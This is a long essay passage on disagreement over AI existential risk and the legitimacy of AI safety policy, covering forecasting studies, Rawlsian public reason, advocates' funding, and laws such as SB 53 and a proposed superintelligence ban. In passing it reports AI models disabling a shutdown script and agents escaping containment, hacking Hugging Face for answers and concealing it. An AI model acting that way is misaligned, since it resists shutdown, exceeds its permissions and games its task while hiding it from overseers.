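If the dispute were about doctrine, people who disagree about the risk should also disagree about values. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had the two sides work together to try to find the source of their disagreement. It ran the project in April and May 2023 and published the findings in March 2024. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists in the subject, and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

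Over eight weeks, sceptics and worried participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why their forecasts stayed so far apart.

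The organisers also asked the participants to look for "cruxes", developments by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether a group such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them.

Despite these differences, the two groups agreed about much of the long-term outlook. Both gave roughly a 90 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed sharply about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The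 worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The organisers traced much of this disagreement to what they called worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did when humans reached new continents. The worried participants also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. These are worldviews in the everyday sense, but they concern how the world works rather than what people should value, so a devout Catholic or a committed utilitarian could start from either.

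Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had referred the worried participants. A critic can still reasonably reply, then, that trust in long arguments is what one might expect of people who learned to reason in that community. The study can't show whether worried people elsewhere reason the same way. Readers who discussed it on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what the difference meant. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it at length, while a sceptic can simply point to the record. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that these had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgement.

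Later evidence weakens the sceptics' assumption of slow change, at least for AI's abilities. In September 2025 the institute checked the early results of a larger forecasting tournament it had run in 2022. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both specialists and superforecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to test results that AI systems then achieved. This is much weaker evidence about extinction, because a system can pass a mathematics test earlier than expected and still follow instructions.

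### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers. He found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

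These are again beliefs about machines, and Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the argument that staying switched on and acquiring resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risk. But the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers, and the causation might run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. When Field gave respondents short texts to read, including warnings about AI, their opinions barely changed.

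Field also asked whether some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about, and 57 per cent agreed. This is a more direct test because concern for digital minds is part of the worldview that the critics describe. If fear of catastrophe came with that worldview, people who held one belief should tend to hold the other. Field reports that answers to this question had little correlation with answers to the others. He also says that support was similar across professions, but his figures show safety researchers averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale and academics 3.29. With only about ten safety researchers in the sample, that gap is suggestive at most. About nine in ten of the people Field invited did not respond, which makes all his percentages uncertain.

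His respondents were less divided on the practical issue than the clusters suggest. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

### What public arguments turn on

A larger study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026), used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, an American series popular with technologists. The models broke each guest's argument about AI into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled their other differences.

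On existential risk, about 40 per cent of root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99 per cent. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether society could recover from a serious failure.

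The method found many disagreements about values on other topics, which is some evidence that it isn't missing them here, though people may often leave such disagreements unspoken. On whether AI companions are good for people, values accounted for about a third of the disagreement. When the inventor of a companion app described how it reduced loneliness, a sceptical neuroscientist did not dispute her results but thought human company was better anyway.

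The study is good evidence that disputes over whether AI might destroy humanity are mostly factual, but poor evidence about how people rank that danger against others. The podcast's guests are far from a cross-section of AI's critics, and the study compares people who think AI might destroy humanity with people who think it won't. That comparison would barely detect disagreements about priorities, such as Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms.

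### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers the most developed alternative to the safety advocates' forecast, and they call it a worldview. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because hospitals, firms and governments are slow to change how they work, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish what a model can do from how much organisations depend on it, so rapid gains in ability do not by themselves prove them wrong. They think people can keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, and they would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who may build advanced models.

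Scott Alexander and other writers at the AI Futures Project, who expected much faster change, replied in 2025 that people were already adopting AI unusually quickly and that systems able to do AI research would not have to wait for slow institutions. Later that year, members of the two camps co-wrote an essay on what they had in common. They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, that those systems would not be normal, and that nobody had yet solved alignment. They also agreed that AI companies should be more open about what they are doing. People who held opposing doctrines would have found it hard to agree on these points.

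The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, also describes both agreement and disagreement among the large international group of experts who wrote it. They agree that general-purpose models have improved quickly and that the available safeguards are imperfect, but disagree about how likely people are to lose control of later systems.

### When the science is controversial

A critic can accept that the dispute is mostly factual and still make the charge. Rawls allowed citizens to rely on the conclusions of science only when these are not controversial, and estimates of the risk from AI range from below 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The critic can therefore argue that a law based on one of these estimates fails the test of public reason, as a law based on scripture would.

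Some philosophers would reject the charge because they think public reason restricts only moral claims. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, gives Harry Brighouse and Andrew Lister as examples. Brighouse argues that people's moral beliefs are bound up with their identities in a way that their factual beliefs are not. If he is right, the charge does not apply to safety advocates' factual claims. But Bellolio points out that public reason would then allow an official to refuse to act on climate change because he thinks it is a hoax. It would also allow a president to ignore the danger from AI because he thinks that danger is a hoax.

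Bellolio thinks governments owe citizens a justification for both the facts and the values behind coercive laws. This is partly because people tend to accept facts that suit their worldview, which makes facts and values hard to separate. The growing gap between American liberals and conservatives over AI may be an example. Bellolio's view seems right, since a person fined under a law has a complaint if the law rests on an invented danger, however sound its values. But it is hard to decide which disputed facts a government may use.

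#### Leaving disputed claims out

In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, Kappel (2021) proposes that a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if the experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. This rule works well for climate change, where it prevents a citizen who rejects the consensus from vetoing a carbon tax.

Applied to AI, the rule excludes much more than the critics want. The sponsor of a bill to ban the largest training runs couldn't cite a 20 per cent risk of extinction, because experts dispute that figure. But the sponsor of a bill to free AI developers from liability for catastrophic accidents couldn't claim that such accidents are impossible, because experts dispute that too. The rule also excludes Andreessen's assurance that AI won't come to life and kill people, and Trump's that robots won't take over.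 Even the sceptics in the forecasting study did not claim that AI was safe, and many of them found their own figure worryingly high. The parity objection to the accelerationists' values therefore applies equally to their factual claims.

The presumption of liberty is weaker for activities that endanger others, so a defender of unrestricted AI development who appeals to it would need to show that AI isn't such an activity. He can't do that by citing a forecast that the rule has excluded.

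Experts broadly accept that the risk is disputed among them, and that nobody has proved that people could control a system far more capable than themselves. A legislator could still offer either point as a reason for gathering more evidence. It is unclear who the relevant experts are, since a forecast about superintelligence might call for computer scientists, economists or people who are good at forecasting, and no established institution is responsible for settling the question.

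In *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, Jønch-Clausen and Kappel looked for a reason Rawls could give for privileging uncontroversial science and found none that worked. Kappel still defends the consensus rule in a later article, but concedes that some rational and well-informed people may not accept it. A critic who uses the rule against AI policy is therefore relying on a principle that reasonable people dispute.

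#### Admitting whatever follows shared methods

Badano and Bonotti (2020), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, think Rawls asked for too much agreement. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but they disagree about how fast, and about what particular measures would achieve in particular regions. Lawmakers need those details, so they could use very little science if they were limited to undisputed conclusions.

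They propose that a scientific argument should count as a public reason if it follows standards that citizens share, even when other experts reach a different conclusion. They take these standards from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a good theory fits the observations, is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, explains more than it was designed to explain, is simple, and leads to new discoveries. Ordinary citizens don't have to follow the argument themselves, as long as a person of normal ability could have learned to.

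They add that people must also agree that the standards apply to the subject, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. Their example is the attempt to prove God's existence by analysing the concept of God. A follower of Kant may accept conceptual analysis in mathematics but deny that it can reveal anything about the supernatural. The believer and the Kantian then have no shared standard for that subject, so the proof is not a public reason.

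Some of Field's respondents object to AI forecasts in a similar way. One wrote that trends cannot predict the future, and that anyone with a scientific mind knows this. The sceptics in the forecasting study doubted that long theoretical arguments were much use for prediction. If enough reasonable people think no scientific method applies to machines that do not exist yet, the forecasts start to resemble natural theology.

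That objection does not apply to every claim about AI, since researchers can study how an existing model behaves. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a set of problems. The models may have been trying to complete their task rather than to survive, and researchers can investigate this by changing the instructions and rerunning the test. This kind of work plainly meets Badano and Bonotti's standard. The claim that later, more capable systems will behave the same way is less certain, but it is also about the natural world, and evidence can count against it.

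A precise probability of doom is the least public part of the case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that no standard method exists for calculating one and that each estimate reflects personal judgement. Loi and colleagues complain that such figures look like coin-toss frequencies but are really polls of opinion. A legislator would do better to cite the tests and the reasoning than the number.

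Bellolio's *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism* (2019) suggests an even weaker test, which excludes only claims that contradict established facts. Both the warnings and most of the reassurances would pass it, and legislators would have to weigh them.

Doctrine can still enter through an expert's advice, if an adviser calls a risk unacceptable without saying whose lives count. Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that scientists who advise policymakers have a duty to follow public reason themselves. For AI, that would mean choosing risk thresholds on grounds that other citizens could accept. Most citizens could see why we might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone alive, but acting on a one-in-a-billion chance might make sense only to someone who counts trillions of possible future people.

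### Precaution without probabilities

Governments sometimes have to act before the experts agree. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases, but in its loosest form it would justify banning almost anything, since almost anything might lead to disaster. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, limits it with conditions he takes largely from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls discussed when it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On Gardiner's version, it does when:

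1. decision-makers have no reliable information about how probable the outcomes are;
2. they care relatively little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have outcomes that they can hardly accept;
4. the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The lack of reliable probabilities is here part of the case for caution, though the critics hold it against AI policy. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that risk aversion, which people can have even when they know the odds, is a better basis for precaution than the lack of reliable probabilities.

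The claim that people care little about the gains is much more doubtful, especially for those who are seriously ill or expect superintelligence to end ageing. Gardiner's principle gives such people little reason to accept a long delay. It gives a stronger reason to people who are content with slower medical progress, or who think more limited AI systems could provide most of the cures.

People can hardly accept extinction, but Gardiner's principle also requires that the cautious option not lead to something as bad. A ban that needed worldwide surveillance, or that handed advanced AI to a dictatorship, might lead to such an outcome. The principle therefore favours some precautions over others.

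Requiring that outcomes be realistic reopens the dispute about evidence. Advocates need more than a story to meet this requirement, but they don't need a precise probability. A danger is much more than an invention when it is supported by a plausible account of how control could fail and by tests in which models do some of the things the account predicts.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges the idea that one principle can capture precaution, and describes several precautionary practices in navigation that can't be ranked on a single scale of strictness. A captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and keeps well clear of the rocks. These precautions make sense for different reasons, and the crew can agree on all of them while disagreeing about how close the rocks are.

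## Whether the advocates' motives and money count against their policies

A legislator may think the evidence justifies some precaution against AI and still hesitate because of who brought it to her. Suppose she learns that the adviser who drafted her bill hopes to see the galaxy full of digital minds, and that a billionaire with similar hopes pays his salary. She may trust the bill less, even though its wording has not changed.

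### The abolitionists and Martin Luther King

Many Americans fought slavery because they thought it was a sin, and Martin Luther King, a Baptist minister, appealed to God's law in opposing segregation. If a contested motive made a policy illegitimate, abolition would have been illegitimate. The legal scholar David A. J. Richards thinks Rawls treated these movements as he did because a liberal theory that ruled out their dissent would be inadequate to its task.

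Rawls at first allowed citizens to argue from religion in an unjust society only if they thought, or would have thought on reflection, that their political ideals needed this support to succeed. The philosopher Paul Weithman objected that this didn't fit King, whose faith guided his whole life rather than serving to strengthen a political theory. Rawls then adopted the proviso, which requires only that sufficient public reasons be given in due course. In a footnote to *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he says he does not know whether King or the abolitionists saw themselves as meeting such a condition. He thinks they could have, and that they would have if they had known and accepted the idea of public reason.

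By the same reasoning, a longtermist can ask for a law that makes AI developers report dangerous failures, and the law is no less legitimate because she also cares about people who might live in a million years. But she has to show that the law would protect people in ways other citizens have reason to want.

The comparison only partly helps safety advocates, though. Rawls saw no difficulty in siding with Lincoln against Stephen Douglas, Lincoln's opponent in the 1858 debates over slavery, on public reasons alone. Equal basic liberties are a constitutional essential, and no AI policy has as secure a justification, since reasonable people dispute both the danger and what would be lost by avoiding it. King was also open about his religion, whereas critics accuse some safety advocates of hiding their beliefs.

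### What sincerity requires

Public reason can seem to encourage hypocrisy, because if citizens must offer reasons that others could accept, some will say whatever others accept. In *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2010), the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman answers this objection with a principle of sincere public justification, which he defends against a stricter rule and a laxer one.

Suppose the adviser testifies for a bill that requires outside tests of powerful AI systems before release. He tells a committee that the tests could prevent the deaths of many people now alive, but he is motivated by the thought of trillions of future lives. The stricter rule requires advocates to be motivated by the public reasons they give, so he would break it. Robert Audi proposed a rule of this kind, under which religious citizens should not support coercive laws unless adequate secular reasons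 motivate them. The laxer rule would require the adviser only to have a good public justification in mind, and he could offer the committee a different one that he doesn't believe.

Schwartzman's principle lies between these. Advocates must believe the public reasons they offer and believe those reasons are sufficient, but something else may motivate them. The adviser therefore passes if he thinks that protecting the living is reason enough for the tests. He fails if he thinks it isn't and mentions it because it polls well. He also fails if he has a sound case about accidents in hospitals but frightens the committee by predicting certain doom, which he privately thinks is unlikely.

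Rawls's wording supports this reading. He requires citizens to "sincerely believe" that the reasons they would offer are sufficient, but does not require those reasons to be their motive. Schwartzman's main argument for speaking sincerely in public is that exchanging reasons improves decisions. If another witness proves that the tests would save nobody, an adviser who believed his own argument has to reconsider, while one who never believed it will offer a new one, and the committee will have learned nothing about whether to pass the bill.

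*Motive Matters*, a paper on liberalism and insincerity, presents a hard case for anyone who thinks motives are irrelevant. A man opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, and without that dislike he would oppose it less or not at all. Reasonable people can oppose the policy, and he may be able to repeat their arguments, but he is hardly a reasonable citizen using public reason. The paper concedes that the problem may seem trivial in a theory of an ideal society, which can simply define reasonable people as those who are actually motivated by the good reasons they give for disagreeing.

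The man's dislike counts against him but not against his side of the dispute, since other people may take that side for reasons they sincerely hold. His motive also differs from a longtermist's, because he denies some citizens equal respect, while a longtermist usually adds future people to those whose interests count. Motives matter more when a law leaves much to an official's discretion. A regulator who may refuse any system that carries "unacceptable risk" will interpret that phrase according to what he cares about, and no one can predict his interpretation from the public reasons for the law.

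Sincerity does not require advocates to disclose everything. Schwartzman (2008) argued in *Judicial Sincerity* that judges meet the demands of legitimacy if they sincerely justify their decisions, even if full candour would be better. By analogy, the adviser need not open his testimony with his hopes for the galaxy. But if a senator asks whether his estimate of the benefits includes future generations, he can't say no when it does, or give an answer he knows will mislead her.

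Advocates may also argue from premises they don't hold, which Rawls calls conjecture, as long as they say so. Bostrom did this when he declined to defend the person-affecting stance of his paper on timing. A secular campaigner who tells Catholics that their teaching supports limits on AI should likewise make clear that he doesn't share it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a law could rest entirely on arguments of this sort, with a different one for each group. Rawls thought that finding reasons for particular groups "here and there until all are covered" was not public justification. In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Billingham defends the alternative, that citizens may have different reasons for the same law, including reasons from their own comprehensive doctrines. This view would suit an alliance as mixed as the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence,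 but it would not excuse an organiser who falsely told each signatory that they shared the same outlook.

### How advocates have changed their pitch

Some advocates have openly discussed which arguments to use. Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, advised effective altruists to simplify their introductory pitch. He thought people had enough reason to act on most of the movement's recommendations if they believed there was at least a 1 per cent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in their lifetime, and at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a biological threat doing so. A 1 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. He therefore called talk of longtermism in introductory material "an unnecessary distraction". Nanda was an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, which he disclosed in the post.

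Many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. The careers service 80,000 Hours, which began as a general guide to doing good, now focuses on AI, and some local effective altruism groups have become AI safety groups.

Some members complain that introductory courses put discrimination and copyright ahead of extinction, so that a person can finish one without learning that anybody fears extinction. They also describe organisations that take up smaller, more conventional questions to gain credibility, which they hope to use later against existential risk. These members worry that people who hide their main concern for long enough may adopt the conventional priorities as their own and forget why they wanted influence. A critic outside the movement would be more troubled that they were hiding it.

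The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the harshest accusation. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that the movement's founders planned from the start to use global poverty to attract people and then steer them towards AI. She quotes a good deal of evidence from the movement's own forums. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA", and that sending money to Africa should be. The same year Scott Alexander reported that even supporters of AI charities thought they "should be kind of quiet about it" in public. In 2017 Ozy Brennan, who later defended the movement against Torres, observed that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's research institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples.

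These quotations show that several influential people chose public arguments for their effect, and that some recruits felt misled. They don't establish that everyone shared a plan from the start. Techdirt also quotes a 2019 guide for members that recommended mentioning a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel tricked. The poverty work did more than attract recruits, since the movement's donors did pay for the malaria nets.

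The accusation also concerns a different omission from Nanda's. The people Weiss-Blatt quotes wanted to talk about poverty and keep quiet about AI, while Nanda wanted to discuss AI without the philosophy. Someone who campaigns today on the risk of human extinction is not hiding an interest in AI, although they may be hiding why they care.

### A dropped premise or a hidden one

On the innocent reading, advocates stopped mentioning longtermism because their argument never needed it. Nanda's case fits this reading well. In the forum version of his post, *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, he writes that he is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views and does not really identify as a longtermist. A pitch without longtermism was closer to what he believed, so by Schwartzman's principle it was more sincere than the usual pitch.

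It fits some other people less well. In the comments on the same forum post, one reader objected that the short version left out things that felt essential to their own belief that existential risk is the best thing to work on. A reply conceded that most people who write the movement's pitches are longtermists and shape them to win more recruits. Many of these longtermists probably still think the short argument is sufficient, because people who expect a catastrophe within decades expect to be among its victims. But an outsider can't easily tell them from longtermists who think the argument is weak and use it because it attracts recruits.

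An advocate who means the public argument and one who uses it as cover would behave differently if the facts changed. Suppose again that safe superintelligence would end all deaths, and that safety research slows until another year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by only a hundredth of a percentage point. That is too little to justify the delay for the sake of people now alive, though it would still be more than enough on the total view. The sincere advocate would stop asking for delay, or say he doubts superintelligence would save so many lives. The other would keep asking for delay and look for a new reason. Advocates could reduce the suspicion by announcing in advance what evidence would lead them to drop a policy. Shulman and Thornley's proposal that longtermists should not lobby privately for more than they ask for publicly has the same purpose.

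Even proof that the advocates were insincere would count against their policies only to a limited extent. Nanda's advice on recruitment belongs to civil society, where Rawls left people free to argue as they please. A law suggested by a cynic can still be legitimate if the legislators who pass it have examined the bill and sincerely accept the public case for it. But they have a reason to check the cynic's figures with someone else, which is harder if the same donor pays everyone they might ask.

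### What the donors spend

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (which includes training and recruiting researchers) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. They were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its giving to all causes in 2025 at just over $1 billion. These totals do not separate out policy work, though the organisation recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

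Few people decide where this money goes. A typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help a leading mathematician start an institute. Speed makes sense to people who think transformative AI may be only a few years away, but it leaves little time for anyone with a different outlook to object.

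The grants also pay for much of the evidence that a legislator would consult. Coefficient gave $160 million to a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million over two years to the safety laboratory Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient also paid for the forecasting study in which sceptics and worried specialists failed to persuade each other, and it is the main funder of the news site Transformer. A senator's staff could check a warning against a data set, a forecast and a news story that all came from its grantees.

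This dependence doesn't make the grantees wrong. The forecasting study's results did not clearly favour the worried side, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticises the network that funds it. The article reports that donors with ties to effective altruism dominate AI safety, partly because they got involved before others did and government agencies had little interest in the research. Funders, researchers and company staff often live and work close together, which creates at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. Interviewees generally thought their colleagues handled these in good faith. The greater danger may be that everyone in the network makes the same mistake and nobody close to them is paid to look for it.

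In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Congress has taken scientists on outside fellowships since the 1970s, and its members often have nobody else on staff who understands a technical bill. But a fellow can affect which experts an office calls and which risks the first draft of a bill addresses, and the public can't detect that influence by reading the finished bill.

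The AI industry has spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The New York Times reported in February that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures date from early in the election year, so the final totals are likely to be higher.

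These sums are not directly comparable with Coefficient's, since a grant for laboratory research buys less political influence than the same amount of campaign advertising. The industry's donors also have an obvious financial interest in the result. The philanthropists' interests are more mixed. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety. They might lose money from a regulation that slowed the whole industry, but might profit from one that only established companies could afford to follow.

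### Which remedy fits which complaint

Sankar's comparison of safety advocates to a vanguard party drew on both their beliefs and their power, and other critics also combine the two. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, attacks longtermism as a moral theory, partly because total utilitarianism implies that an enormous population with barely tolerable lives would be better than a smaller one whose members live well. She also describes how technology billionaires funded the institutes that made longtermism respectable. She would keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protect the parts of universities where scholars study society by other methods.

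Her objection to the theory would be just as good if longtermists had no money. She could make the same objection to the money if the donors were all Catholic, because a handful of rich people should not set a country's technology policy, whatever they believe. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls likewise objects to money in politics without referring to the spender's beliefs. He calls *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, "dismaying".

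Advocates need better public reasons to answer the complaint about doctrine. If a clause in the adviser's bill makes sense only to someone who gives moral weight to trillions of possible people, publishing a list of his donors will not make it acceptable to a citizen who doesn't. The sponsor has to find another justification or remove the clause.

The complaint about influence is often about the bills that nobody drafts, so better reasons won't answer it. A law against discrimination by hiring software may have an excellent public justification and still be delayed for years because no foundation pays for fellows to work on it. The remedies for this are disclosure and a wider range of funders and participants.

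Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Offices could publish who pays each fellow, and witnesses could name their main funders when they testify, much as Nanda named his employer. Funders would have to be more open too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, was compiled from Coefficient's public grants, without knowledge of the total for its nonpublic ones. However, disclosure alone doesn't give a legislator another expert to consult when every expert she can find has the same funder.

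More donors would help only if they made their own decisions. Coefficient says its new name reflects its work with several donors, but if the same grantmakers decide how to spend the money, new donors only make the fund larger. A government research agency, a trade union or a church could support work that no effective altruist would choose. Crary's ban on private money would go further, but if it took effect before public money replaced the grants, almost no one outside the AI companies could study their most powerful systems.

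Wider participation is the slowest of these remedies. Cremer and Kemp's citizens' assemblies are one form of it. An ordinary committee can do something similar by hearing from nurses, insurers and people rejected for jobs by automated systems before anyone drafts a bill. The committee can do all of this without asking the adviser about his hopes for the distant future.

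## Which AI policies depend on the contested premises

A committee that ignores the adviser's hopes for the distant future still has to find out whether his bill depends on them. It can do so in five steps:

1. State exactly what the policy compels, whom it binds and what happens to people who disobey.
2. List the reasons its sponsors give.
3. Cross out every premise that only someone who accepts part of the bundle would grant, such as the total view or the hope of a posthuman future.
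4. Ask whether the remaining reasons would justify the same burden in another dangerous field, such as aviation or nuclear power.
5. Put the case for doing nothing through the same steps.

The fourth step is needed because some public reason for a policy nearly always remains after the third, but it may be too weak to justify the policy. "Somebody might die" is a public reason, for example, but it would also support banning ladders. Rawls required public reasons to be sufficient, and the burdens people accept from aircraft inspections are a fair guide to what ordinary safety concerns can justify.

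Aviation and nuclear power have a record of accidents, but the worst AI disasters people fear have never happened. Sometimes a better comparison is a danger that governments dealt with before anyone was hurt. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that combined the DNA of different species. Some scientists feared that such experiments might create new diseases, though none ever had. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study them. The board recommended allowing the experiments with extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

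As for the fifth step, a legislature that rejects an AI bill leaves companies to decide how much danger the public faces. The presumption of liberty favors that arrangement, but less strongly where an activity endangers other people. Rival doctrines, such as Pope Leo's view of human enhancement, need the same scrutiny.

### Reporting and testing rules

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employee whistleblowers, and large developers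 can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but developers don't need the state's permission to release a model.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

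The case for this policy doesn't depend on the contested premises. Fifty deaths is comparable to the toll of a plane crash, and a legislator can want to prevent that without holding any view about the far future. The burden is also light compared with other fields. Operators of American nuclear plants need a licence and must notify the federal regulator of an emergency within an hour.

Companies have now reported actual cases of models "evading control." A critic might object that the idea comes from Yudkowsky's circle, but that objection is about the idea's origin, and these cases weaken it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

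The European Union's AI Act goes further. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model.

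These reasons are public too. The Act's preamble lists loss of control and models that copy themselves alongside discrimination and disinformation, so the Act clearly wasn't based on a single movement's fears. Car makers and drug companies are already subject to compulsory testing and recalls.

The phrase "society as a whole" is a weakness, because an official with strong views about humanity's destiny could interpret it very broadly. The voluntary code of practice narrows it by naming four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list omits discrimination, which Silva and Oduro also found missing from most developers' own frameworks.

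Opponents of such rules can also offer public reasons, including the cost of compliance and the risk of exposing trade secrets. A legislator may find these reasons sufficient, though companies with half a billion dollars in revenue can afford some compliance costs.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would compel far more. It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying such systems and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by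 Casar, Sanders* (2026), would have to submit plans before developing them.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", as Sanders and Casar call it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released before the full text.

The sponsors' stated reasons concern present danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the escaped OpenAI agents and notes that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It warns that AI could help someone make a biological weapon that kills tens of millions of people, and accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of failing to act on promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. On a call with reporters, Sanders compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster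 or a global pandemic, and mentioned dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system.

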